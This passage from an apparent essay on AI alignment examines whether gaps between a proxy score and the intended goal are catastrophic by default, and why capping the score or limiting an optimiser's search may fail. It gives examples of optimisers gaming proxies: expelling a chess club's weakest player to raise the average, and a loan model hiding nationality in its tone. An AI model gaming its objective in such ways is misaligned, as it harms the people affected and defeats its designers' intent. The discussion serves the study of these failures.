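The first two steps are hard to dispute, and the fourth is a good reason for care when errors are irreversible. The third doesn't sufficiently support Maier and colleagues' claim that disastrous gaps are plausibly the default. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur, and not knowing how often they occur doesn't make the bad case more likely than the good one.

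A limit is also hard to set when nobody knows where the danger begins. In the club, a cap on the score wouldn't help, because an optimiser allowed to raise the average by at most 50 points can gain all 50 by expelling one player.

Limiting how much an optimiser searches can also fail, because a harmful solution is sometimes easier to find than the intended one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the intuition behind such limits, which is that an optimiser has to search harder to find a way of cheating than to find the behaviour its designer wants. That is plausible for a loan model that learns to hide nationality in its tone. But an optimiser can find the weakest player by sorting a list of ten names, and it would have to search much longer to find a good way to teach that player chess.
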